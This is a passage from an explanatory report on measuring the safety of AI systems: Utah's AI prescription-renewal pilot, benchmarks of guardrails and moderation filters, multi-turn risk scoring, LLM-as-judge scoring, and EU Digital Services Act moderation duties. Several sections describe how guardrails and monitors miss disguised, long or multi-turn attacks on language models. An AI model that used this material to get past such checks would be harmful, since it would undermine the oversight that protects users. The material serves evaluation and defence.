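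Automation bias can make an unsafe system look better, because doctors who miss more of its errors agree with it more often. Suppose the AI recommends 72 renewals and five of them are wrong. A doctor who works independently catches four of the five and agrees with the AI on 68 of the 72, or 94%. A doctor who relies on the AI catches only one and agrees on 71, or 99%.

Doctronic's doctors wanted more information on 9% of the renewals the AI recommended and disagreed with 31% of its escalations. The higher rate for escalations may mean that the AI was too cautious, or that the doctors were used to approving refills quickly. Since the doctors worked for a company that hopes to expand the service, it would help to have independent doctors judge the same cases.

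The state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare. If those reviewers also see the AI's recommendation first, they may lean towards it in the same way. Hiding the recommendation until they have made their own decision would be better, and it would add almost no work in phase one because a doctor has to read each case anyway. The state could also include a few cases with known mistakes and count how many the doctors catch.

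To find questions that the AI failed to ask, a doctor or pharmacist would have to interview some of the patients separately and check their health records, because hiding the recommendation would not reveal those questions. Even 50 such interviews might show whether people like the woman with the sore knee are failing to mention their ibuprofen.

Doctronic's application relied on an earlier comparison with doctors, by a team that included both founders. In 500 urgent-care video visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The first doctors' 91% agreement in the pilot is lower than the 99.2% for treatment plans, but it concerns a different task, because renewals often depend on how a patient has changed over several months, which a single urgent visit rarely tests.

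### The rule of three

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents from Doctronic or the public. In cases where its AI and its doctors disagreed, Doctronic had rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". This is good news, but with so few cases, the true rate of serious incidents could still be fairly high.

Suppose the true chance of a serious event is p for each case, and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with no events, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

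(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

With no serious events in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, and with none in 1,000 cases, it could be as high as 0.3%. If Doctronic handled 20,000 renewals a year, those upper limits would mean 240 and 60 serious events, though the true number could well be zero. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 cases without a serious event.

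Phase one would provide far weaker evidence for the blood thinners. If doctors reviewed only seven blood thinner requests and found no serious mistakes, the rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 35%. (The shortcut gives 43% because it is inaccurate for very small numbers.) If doctors check only a tenth of the 1,000 patients in phase two, as Fierce Healthcare's account implies, and find no serious mistakes, the upper limit on the rate would be 3%, not 0.3%.

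Counting injuries in phase one also can't provide a limit for the AI working alone. A doctor approved every renewal, so the absence of injuries is evidence about the AI and the doctor together. To assess the AI alone, the state has to count the dangerous renewals that the AI recommended and doctors stopped. That count depends on doctors noticing the danger, and automation bias makes them less likely to notice it.

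In phase three, a rare problem could take a long time to find. Suppose the AI handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes one serious mistake in every 1,000, or about two a month. Doctors who read a random 5%, or 100 renewals, have less than a 10% chance of seeing one in any given month, and only about a 70% chance of seeing at least one in a year. They would find serious mistakes sooner, for the same amount of work, if their sample included more blood thinners and fewer vitamins.

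These limits apply to one version of the system. If Doctronic tunes the AI to escalate less, or adds new drugs as Pavelle hopes to, evidence from the older version may no longer hold. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, warned of this kind of "scope creep" in a commentary that TechTarget describes. She observed that once a tool is in use, companies may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it got at first.

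### The medical board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state recommending that it suspend the program immediately, pending further discussion. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also objected to treating refills as paperwork, writing that each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, supported their recommendation.

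The state refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Its main reason was that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI must ask about the same things the board had listed, and that the state can cancel the pilot at any time. It also said the board's role is advisory and invited the members to help review the results. Pavelle said the company was taking part in the process as designed, according to News From The States.

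Live review was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, because suspending it would have removed little immediate risk and the state would have lost the chance to collect evidence. But live review doesn't address the board's worry about the later stage, when the AI issues renewals before any doctor has seen them. The state promised that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before moving on, but the state's letter doesn't define this with an agreement rate or a maximum number of mistakes. The contract lists what to measure but sets no passing scores.

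The state offered to share agreement rates with the board. Those rates have problems, so the board would learn more from the individual cases in which doctors stopped a renewal. The office has since set up a joint working group with the board, so board members may be able to ask for those cases.

The two sides also needed to settle who pays if a patient is harmed. The waiver protects Doctronic from some state enforcement but leaves patients free to sue. But in May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service denied all liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims over these renewals. These changes would give Doctronic a stronger reason to look for serious mistakes, since it could have to pay for them.

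### The October expansion

In October 2026 Utah added three more health pilots. Nolla Health's pilot is the furthest along, and its AI writes first-time prescriptions for acne creams, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise plans, but neither pilot had begun. All three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026).

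Nolla's review also has three stages, with smaller numbers than Doctronic's. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. By the rule of three, if 100 patients have no serious events, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 500 patients, the limit is 0.6%. Those limits are easier to accept for acne creams than for blood thinners. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and the pilot excludes oral drugs and severe acne.

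Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. As with Doctronic's 91%, we can't treat this figure as a measure of accuracy unless we know whether the clinicians saw the AI's recommendation before making their own.

Another Utah pilot, with the company Legion Health, relies more on fixed rules for escalation. Its AI also renews prescriptions, but it must hand the patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

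Utah can waive its own laws but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene in Utah's refill program, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), and that leaves most of the checking to the state.

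*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the October launch included outside evaluators. *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026) describes state contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test AI tools and report back. Hospitals could supply information missing from Doctronic's first results, because they have patients' full records and would know if someone came in with a bleed a week after a renewal.

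## Tests and proposals for measuring the safety of a whole system

Whatnot, DoorDash, Meta and Doctronic published figures about their own systems, which outsiders can rarely test. But researchers can test the filters that companies sell, and they can collect cases in which an AI application has failed.

For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 conversations for which the exact words, or most of them, were public. In one, Meta's chatbot BlenderBot told a user that a Dutch politician was a terrorist. The researchers also wrote a version of each conversation in which the chatbot behaves properly, which gave them 136 test cases, half of them harmless.

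### How many recorded failures a filter would have caught

The researchers ran ten moderation systems and three general-purpose LLMs on these cases. The table shows six of the moderation systems and all three LLMs.

| System | Failures caught, of 68 | Corrected conversations wrongly flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
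| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| LangchainEval | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The other four systems caught 35% to 50% of the failures and wrongly flagged 18% to 28% of the corrected conversations. Le Jeune and colleagues report a false positive rate of 40% for LLM Guard, but that is the share of its 87 flags that were wrong, or one minus precision. Its false positive rate as usually defined, the share of corrected conversations it wrongly flagged, is 51%.

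Many of the filters did badly because they were designed to detect other kinds of harm. Le Jeune and colleagues classed a third of the failures as misinformation. A filter trained on insults and threats can't detect that an airline's chatbot has promised a discount that doesn't exist. The general-purpose LLMs had the whole conversation and a list of ten hazards to look for. That list came from the same incidents, so the LLMs might do worse on new kinds of failure.

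The scoring also favoured filters that read one message at a time. In the original conversations, the researchers counted a flag on any message as a catch, even a message from the user. In the corrected versions, they checked only the chatbot's messages. A filter that flagged the user's question, which is the same in both versions, therefore got credit for a catch and no penalty for a false alarm.

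The choice of cases puts the filters at a disadvantage because the set includes only failures that got past whatever safeguards the company was using at the time. The catch rates are therefore closer to what a filter would add to existing safeguards than to its recall on everything a chatbot writes. That is useful to know, but 68 cases are too few to measure it precisely. Chance alone could move Azure's 49% by about 12 points either way, and the researchers warn against using the set as a quantitative benchmark.

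If one in every 100 conversations contained a failure, instead of one in two, GPT-4o's precision would drop from 92% to 11% at the same error rates. The real figure would probably be higher than 11%, because ordinary conversations should set off fewer false alarms than corrected versions of notorious ones. All three LLMs are now old, and there appears to be no published retest with newer models or filters.

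### Security, usefulness and delay

A service could catch every failure by blocking every answer. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what is lost by making a system more secure. They define residual risk as the chance that a guardrail passes a harmful output, which is one minus recall. They weigh this against the loss of usefulness, meaning how much worse the answers get after filtering, and the loss of usability, which covers false positives and added delay. They hypothesize that reducing residual risk always increases at least one of these losses.

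Their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash fit the hypothesis. The researchers scored each guardrail by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. When they prompted the model to reason step by step, its score on one set of disguised attacks rose from 0.78 to 0.90. But its score on harmless requests that look harmful fell from 0.96 to 0.82, and the average time per attack prompt rose from 0.4 to 1.9 seconds.

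A good score on harmless requests means little by itself, because a filter that never blocked anything would also get one. Azure's filter scored a perfect 1.00 on requests that only look harmful, but 0.01 on one of the attack sets.

However, the trade-off matters only when a service already has the best product available. Enkrypt AI's guardrail, for example, beat the one from Guardrails AI on all ten test sets and took about a seventh of the time, so a customer who switched would gain on every measure. All the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, so someone else should repeat the comparison.

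Kumar and colleagues tested each guardrail separately, so their results can't show which ones would work well together. On very long prompts, Azure's filter scored 0.77 and GPT-4o 0.46, although GPT-4o was far better on most other attacks. Azure's filter might be a valuable second layer for long prompts, but readers could check this only if the researchers also published which prompts each guardrail missed.

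### Adding up risk over a conversation

Many filters judge one message at a time, which fails when the harm is spread over several. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, propose a running score for the conversation. It combines three signals, each scaled from 0 to 1:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × compliance.

Drift measures how far the conversation has moved from its original subject. Disclosure measures how much sensitive information the assistant has revealed about a person or organisation, and the last details of a profile count more than the first. Compliance rises when the assistant refuses less often than it did earlier. By default, the system issues a warning when the score passes 0.45.

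Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant for a colleague's office, then their shift, then their car. After two answers, drift is 0.1, disclosure is 0.2 and compliance is 0.5, which means no change in refusals. The score is 0.035 + 0.09 + 0.10 = 0.225. After six answers, disclosure has reached 0.8, which raises the score to 0.495, and the system warns someone, although no single answer was alarming.

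The formula is easy to follow, but it barely worked in the researchers' tests. A randomly chosen harmful conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one only about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. To catch 90% of the harmful conversations, they would have had to flag two-thirds of the harmless ones.

A small neural network trained on the same signals raised the 60% to 99%. But most of the conversations came from templates, and the figure fell to 83% when another LLM reworded them. A modified network, trained so that it couldn't rely on the type of attack, stayed at 92%. Neither version worked well on new types of attack. When Mishra and colleagues trained the original network on two types and tested it on the third, it did worse than guessing on two of the three types.

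They also tested the network on 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary chats. It ranked an attack above an ordinary chat 92% of the time, but at the threshold they had chosen on the artificial conversations, it caught only 21% of the attacks. The ranking carried over to the new data but the threshold did not, so a service that copied both the model and its threshold would have missed about four in five of these attacks.

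It may be simpler to give a guardrail model the whole conversation, as Whatnot does. Qwen3Guard, an open model that Mishra and colleagues used for comparison, ranked the human-written attacks above the ordinary chats more than 99% of the time. Qwen3Guard takes longer to run than the small network, and a model can still misjudge material it sees in full. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) tested models on real videos that are harmful only when the viewer combines their parts. None of the models caught more than 40% of them. Without extra guidance, GPT-5.4, since superseded, caught 12.5% and flagged none of the harmless videos.

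### The missing figures on cost and time

A company putting an LLM into a live system also needs to know how long each decision takes and what it costs. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, looked for these figures in 49 sources: 18 on fraud and investigation, 14 on moderation, and 17 on problems common to both, such as attacks on the model.

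None of the 18 fraud and investigation sources gave a clear figure for the time per decision or the cost in dollars. The moderation sources were somewhat better, with four of the 14 giving evidence on efficiency or cost. None of the fraud and investigation sources tested calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 transactions an 80% chance of being fraudulent, about 80 of them will be. Without calibration, an engineer who sets the threshold at 80% doesn't know what error rate to expect.

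Gabani proposes a checklist of the minimum evidence for using an LLM in live work.

| Item | What the company should be able to answer |
|---|---|
| Time | How fast must the whole process be, and what share of cases goes to the LLM? |
| Cost | What does each LLM decision cost at the expected volume, and is the benefit worth it? |
| Threshold | Which outputs trigger an action, which go to a person, and which lead to nothing? |
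| Explanations | Does evidence support the LLM's reasons, and would tests expose invented ones? |
| Attacks | What happens when someone hides instructions in a message or plants false documents? |

As an example, Gabani applies the checklist to a system of LLM agents that investigates credit-card fraud. Its developers evaluated 500 investigations and reported the number of steps, the amount of text processed and how well the conclusions followed from the evidence. That is more than most sources report, but the developers did not include the time per decision, the cost in dollars, a threshold or any test against attackers.

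The checklist is practical because a company can answer most of it before launch, but the company could answer all five questions well without knowing whether fraud had fallen. Gabani acknowledges that the list is incomplete and wants separate reports on the people involved, covering things such as reviewers' workload and what happens to users.

The survey has other limits. Gabani worked alone, so nobody else classified the same sources to check the judgements. An update in May 2026 included a separate search for moderation systems already in use, but no matching search for the cost and speed of fraud systems. This may explain part of the difference between the two fields. Banks' own fraud systems hardly appear in the survey. The zeros also reflect what people publish. A bank surely knows how long its fraud checks take, but has good reasons not to publish details that could help criminals.

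### A score that calls in a person

Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, ask when an LLM's judgement is good enough for work where mistakes can kill. The researchers, most of them at the University of York, built a demonstration around preparing patients for surgery. One LLM plays the anaesthetist and writes a summary of the patient's risks. Others play specialists, such as a cardiologist or a lung doctor, and write their own summaries from the same record. A final LLM compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100:

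score = 100 × (0.30 coverage + 0.30 critical items + 0.20 correctness + 0.10 priorities + 0.10 actions).

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. Coverage is the share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist also lists. Critical items are dangers that doctors have put on a fixed list. If the anaesthetist misses one major item on that list, the critical items part can be at most 0.4, the total can't exceed 69, and the case goes to a person. A total of 90 or more counts as high agreement, 70 to 89 as medium, 40 to 69 as low, and below 40 as very low.

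Suppose a patient was once treated with bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug. High levels of oxygen during surgery can then cause fatal lung damage, even years later. The lung specialist lists ten risks, including bleomycin, which is on the fixed list. The anaesthetist's summary omits bleomycin but includes the other nine.

| Part of the score | Only the anaesthetist misses bleomycin | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|
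| Coverage | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Critical items | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Correctness | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Priorities | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Actions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted total | 79 | 100 |
| Result | Capped at 69, sent to a person | High agreement, no review |

The first result shows why the cap is necessary. Without it, a case with a potentially fatal omission would have scored 79, or medium agreement, because everything else got good marks. The second result is a common-cause failure. If the bleomycin appears only in an old letter that both LLMs overlook, they agree perfectly and nobody checks. Clegg and colleagues point out this weakness. Disagreement is a good reason to ask for human review, but agreement between two LLMs reading the same record is weak evidence that they missed nothing in it.

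They also criticise how the LLM arrives at its numbers. The LLM is told to "penalise" inaccurate statements, but not by how much. The researchers describe coverage as an overlap index, which is normally calculated by dividing the shared risks by all the different risks on both lists, but their example divides by the specialist's risks alone. If the anaesthetist had listed 15 risks, nine of them shared, coverage would be 0.9 by the example's method and 0.56 by the normal one. They recommend leaving such calculations to ordinary software, which gives the same answer every time and lets an inspector trace it.

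The demonstration uses an imaginary clinic, and the researchers give no error rates, so it can't show whether the score would protect patients. It is more useful for finding weak points in a safety argument before anyone relies on the argument.

### Putting a price on the whole deployment

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, want to score everything that happens to a request. Their measure, risk-adjusted deployment efficiency, treats a system as a set of decisions about when to use a cheap or an expensive model, when to look something up or use stored memory, when to check an answer, and when to hand the case to a person. The average cost of a request is

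C = running the model + retries + human review + Σ pₖLₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of a particular kind of failure and Lₖ is the damage it does. The score is then

RADE = U − λC.

U is the average value of correctly completed requests, and λ converts costs into the same units as U. If U and the costs are both in dollars, λ is 1.

Some harms, such as a severe medical error, cannot sensibly be assigned a value. Abbas and colleagues leave these out of the sum and set a maximum probability for each. They rule out any system that exceeds one of these limits, however well it scores. They also limit delay, computing resources and the exposure of private data.

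Suppose the used-goods marketplace wants an LLM to settle refund claims. A correct decision is worth $2 and a wrong one does $20 of damage. The marketplace can use a small model with little review, or a larger model that sends more claims to a person.

| Average per claim | Small model | Larger model, more review |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $0.01 | $0.10 |
| Retries | 20% × $0.02 = $0.004 | 5% × $0.10 = $0.005 |
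| Human review | 2% × $3 = $0.06 | 10% × $3 = $0.30 |
| Wrong decisions | 4% × $20 = $0.80 | 1% × $20 = $0.20 |
| Total cost | $0.874 | $0.605 |
| Value of correct decisions | 90% × $2 = $1.80 | 96% × $2 = $1.92 |
| RADE | $0.926 | $1.315 |

The larger model costs ten times as much to run, but it is the better choice because it makes fewer expensive mistakes. If the marketplace counts only its own loss from a wrong decision, which is $1 in staff time, and leaves out the buyer's $19, the ranking reverses. The small model then scores $1.686 and the larger one $1.505. Abbas and colleagues warn about this. They argue that L should include the damage to everyone affected and that the operator shouldn't set these values alone.

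A limit on a harm that hasn't been given a price can also reverse the choice. Suppose the marketplace allows the LLM to reveal a user's home address in at most one claim in 100,000. If the larger model reveals one in every 20,000 claims, the marketplace can't use it, even if it has the better score. But by the rule of three, the marketplace would have to see about 300,000 claims without a leak to be reasonably sure that a system meets the limit.

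The main difficulty with RADE is that its formula needs the probability of each kind of failure for the whole system, which is the number services find hardest to measure. Abbas and colleagues haven't tested RADE on a real deployment and present it as a way to make assumptions visible. They also want the limits to hold separately for each affected group, because averages can hide a group of users who face much more risk.

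Their advice on what to report may be easier to adopt. It includes the rate of human review, the time taken to resolve a case and the number of failures at each level of severity. They also suggest running the same requests through the old and new versions after every update and counting how often the outcome changes, for example from "answer" to "escalate". A moderator could use that count to see whether an update has changed how an LLM applies an old rule, though not whether the change is an improvement.

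### The case for testing the model alone

Testing a model on labelled cases is cheap, repeatable and possible before launch, though it looks crude compared with these proposals. Once people have labelled a thousand messages, engineers can test every new version for little more than the cost of running it. They can also test two versions on exactly the same messages, whereas no service can rerun last month with a different filter. Mistakes made in testing before launch harm nobody.

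Testing a single model can also locate a fault. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a new moderation model that caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses, with thresholds set to flag at most 5% of safe ones. It caught only 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons, and another model did better, so its developers know to work on that category. DoorDash's fall in abuse incidents reflects the whole system but can't show which layer caused it.

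Fixing the false positive rate also makes models easier to compare, because each is allowed the same share of false alarms. But the rate has to suit the service. If 1% of a million messages are harmful, a 5% false positive rate means 49,500 harmless messages are flagged, which would take 825 hours to review at a minute each.

A bad test result is a good reason to reject a model, but a good result isn't enough to show that a service using the model is safe. If a model catches an eighth of the harmful videos in a test, a service that relies on it alone will almost certainly let most such videos through. If the model catches 99%, the service may still fail because the model never receives the dangerous cases, because a rule prevents its result from being used, or because nobody passes on a correct flag, as happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

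Abbas and colleagues give an example of a failure that a model test could easily miss. A router that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model may route nearly every request correctly, yet send the few most dangerous ones to the cheap model. The router and both models would still have good average scores.

### Why outcomes are slow and noisy

A service can measure harm directly by counting incidents, but detecting a small improvement takes a long time. Suppose a service has 100 serious incidents a month, and a new guardrail prevents a tenth of them. Monthly counts of that size vary by about ten either way by chance, so one month with 90 incidents wouldn't show that the guardrail worked. The service would need about 15 months of data before the change and 15 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. By then it would probably have replaced the model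 several times. If the guardrail halved the number of incidents, about two weeks of data on each side would be enough. Counts can therefore confirm large effects on common harms, but they are nearly useless for something as rare as a mass shooting.

The cause of a change is also hard to know, as with DoorDash's and Whatnot's figures, but random assignment can solve this. Gabani cites a livestreaming service that tested a new moderation model on live traffic and compared groups with and without it. Views of unwanted streams were 6–8% lower with the model, which is a modest but real outcome with a fairly clear cause.

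Not every service can run such a trial. If a marketplace protects half its buyers, scammers may turn to the other half, which would make the guardrail look better than it is. For severe harms, it would be wrong to leave one group unprotected just to get a clean comparison.

The end-to-end test falls between the two. Engineers send prepared cases through every layer, including the reviewers, and count how many get through. The two hypothetical systems that missed 600 and 900 of 10,000 harmful messages were almost impossible to tell apart by reading random delivered messages. If engineers instead sent 1,000 harmful messages to test accounts, so that no real buyer received them, the systems would miss about 60 and 90, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The test messages would have to resemble what scammers write.

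## The EU Digital Services Act: legal duties on the whole moderation system

Most services decide for themselves what to measure and how much of it to publish, but the European Union limits that choice. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates the process around moderation tools, from the form for reporting a post to the outside body that can review the platform's final decision. It sets no minimum accuracy for an LLM or any other tool.

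The duties increase with a service's reach. Any service that stores content for its users must accept reports of illegal content and give reasons when it removes something. Platforms that show this content to the public must also run a complaint system, unless they are small companies. The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services are in this group. In August 2026 it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company, so these three services must meet them from around the end of 2026.

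### From a notice to a removal

Suppose a cyclist in Lisbon posts on a large social network a photograph of a bicycle shop with the caption "They sold me a stolen bike." The shop's owner considers the post defamatory and reports it as illegal.

Under Article 16, the form has to let the owner explain why the post is illegal, give the post's exact web address, leave a name and email address, and declare that the report is made in good faith. The platform must confirm that it received the report, decide without undue delay and tell the owner the result. It may use an LLM to decide, but must then tell the owner that it used automation.

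If a careful company could recognise from such a notice that the post is illegal, without a detailed legal examination, the platform counts as knowing about the post and can lose its protection from liability. The owner's notice is not that clear, because the post's legality depends on whether the bike was stolen, which neither an LLM nor a human reviewer can find out from a photograph and a caption. A cautious platform may remove the post anyway, since it loses almost nothing by taking down one complaint about a bicycle shop.

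Article 22 requires platforms to handle notices from trusted flaggers first, though they don't have to agree with them. National authorities can give this status to an organisation that has expertise in a kind of illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. If reviewers can read 1,000 notices a day and trusted flaggers send 200, reviewers can read only 800 from everyone else. An authority can withdraw the status from a flagger that sends too many bad notices.

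The shop's owner might go on to report every unfavourable review. Under Article 23, a platform must warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices, and then stop processing their notices for a time. It must consider both the number and the share of unfounded notices. Someone who sends 15 baseless notices is probably a nuisance if they sent 16 in total, but probably diligent if they sent 300.

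The suspension works against one persistent person, but not against fifty friends of the owner who each send one notice, because none of them is a frequent sender. It also means that a sincere notice from a suspended person goes unread. Reddit's filter for abusive self-harm reports has the same drawback.

### The cyclist's complaint

If the platform removes the post, Article 17 requires it to give the cyclist a statement of reasons. The platform must explain what it did, which facts and which law or rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to contest the decision. The duty also applies when the platform only makes a post less visible. The "shadow-bans" that a Meta insider described would therefore require a statement of reasons in the EU, unless the content was deceptive bulk advertising.

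The cyclist then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. If the police found the bike's serial number on a list of stolen goods, the cyclist could attach their letter as evidence that the first decision-maker didn't have. Under Article 20, the platform must restore the post if the complaint contains sufficient grounds. If the platform had left the post up, the shop's owner could have complained in the same way.

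Article 20 also requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". The first moderation decision can be fully automated, so the law guarantees human involvement only at the complaint stage.

If the complaint fails, the cyclist can take it to any certified dispute body under Article 21. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. It charges the cyclist little or nothing, and the platform pays the body's fees if the cyclist wins. The platform must take part in good faith and report how often it carries out such decisions, but it doesn't have to obey them. The cyclist can also go to court at any point.

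### Threats to life

Article 18 covers the kind of case that OpenAI faced before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A hosting service must promptly inform the police or the courts when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even if the crime is only "likely to take place". OpenAI's policy requires an imminent risk, so a user who described shootings for days without naming a date might meet the EU standard but not OpenAI's.

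Article 18 would not have helped in British Columbia, because it concerns the authorities of EU countries. How far it applies to chatbots is also unclear. The Commission listed ChatGPT as a search engine, but Article 18 applies to services that store content for users, so the listing alone doesn't settle whether private chats are covered. The word "suspicion" also leaves room for judgement, and a company that read it broadly would report many people to the police who were only writing fiction.

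### How often platforms change their minds

Platforms reversed almost 50 million of their decisions about users' content or accounts over two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* puts total complaints at 165 million, so about 30% succeeded.

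The Commission presents the reversals as a success for users, and they were for the people who got their accounts back. The reversals also mean that platforms came to regard almost 50 million of their decisions as wrong, or at least no longer justified. Some of those decisions were reasonable at the time. The cyclist's post, for example, would count as a reversal, although nobody at the platform could have known about the police letter.

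In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved (eucrim, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*). By May 2026, one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, had found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases (Glismann, 2026, *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*). Some platforms had deleted too much and some too little.

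The dispute bodies' 52% reversal rate comes from a small, self-selected group of cases, so it doesn't establish that platforms get half of their decisions wrong, or how many of the other rejected complaints deserved to succeed. People who take a dispute outside the company after losing inside it are unusually determined, and many of them probably have a good case. Platforms rejected about 115 million complaints in two years, or about 29 million every six months if they were spread evenly. The dispute bodies reviewed roughly one case for every 16,000 complaints rejected in a six-month period. The reversal rate is still a good reason to look at the rejected complaints.

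### A low rate and a high rate from one company

Whatnot's 2025 figures for the EU, a 1.3% reversal rate for actions on its own initiative and a 42% success rate for appeals, can both be correct because users appealed fewer than 4% of all its actions:

0.04 × 0.42 = 0.0168.

At most about 1.7% of all moderation actions were reversed, even though appeals had a good chance of success. The overall rate is lower because it includes actions that nobody appealed.

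The share of actions that were wrong depends mostly on those people. Suppose Whatnot decided every appeal correctly, and let *e* be the share of wrong actions among the 96% that nobody contested. The overall error rate is then

0.0168 + 0.96*e*.

The error rate is 1.7% if no uncontested actions were wrong, about 6.5% if 5% of them were, and about 21% if 20% were. The share of uncontested actions that were wrong, *e*, is probably well below 42%, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Whatnot could estimate *e* by having people review 500 random uncontested actions. If they found 25 mistakes, *e* would probably be between 3% and 7%.

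### What counts as an error

Article 15 requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated tools and their "possible rate of error", but it gives no formula, and the reported rate can vary widely depending on the formula used. Suppose a platform's software removes 1,000,000 posts in six months, 60,000 of them wrongly. Users contest 40,000 removals, and the platform reverses 12,000 of them. The platform also carries 500 million harmless posts, and the software misses 560,000 harmful ones.

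| What the company calls its error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals among all harmless posts | 60,000 of 500 million | 0.012% |
| Reversals among all removals | 12,000 of 1,000,000 | 1.2% |
| Wrong removals among all removals | 60,000 of 1,000,000 | 6% |
| Reversals among contested removals | 12,000 of 40,000 | 30% |
| Overlooked posts among all harmful posts | 560,000 of 1,500,000 | 37% |

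All five figures describe the same software in the same six months. A company that published only the first would be reporting accurately. The second figure has another weakness, which is that a company can lower it by rejecting more complaints.

One tool can also make many mistakes even when the company-wide error rate is low, just as Meta can have a problem in one policy area even when its overall precision is high. York and McSherry open the second part of their EFF series, published in July 2026, with a leaked Meta statistic about mistakes by the software that detects terrorist content. They argue in the title that accountability must keep pace with automation.

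Transparency reports have become easier to compare. A common format applies to the largest platforms from the second half of 2025, and they published their first reports in it in February 2026. The format covers the share of decisions made with full or partial automation, the outcomes of appeals and the number of moderators, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Snapchat's parent company, Snap, published its *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) as eleven files. Automated tools and appeals are in separate files, so readers have to open both to compare an error rate with a reversal rate.

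Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. The database and the platforms' transparency reports now use the same categories, so outsiders can look for contradictions between them, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains. This comparison can help catch counting errors but can't reveal wrong decisions, because the same company supplies both sets of figures. If software wrongly removes the cyclist's post as a scam, both the report and the database will list it as a scam.

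A statement of reasons records separately whether software found the post and whether software decided the case, so the automated share in these reports could refer to either. If software finds 90 of 100 removed posts and decides 60 of them without a person, the platform could call its moderation 90% or 60% automated.

Notices can be important even when they lead to only a small share of removals. Suppose software removes 970,000 posts and notices lead to the removal of another 30,000. Notices account for only 3% of removals, but if the software missed 100,000 harmful posts, users found 30% of those.

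### Whether the human review is real

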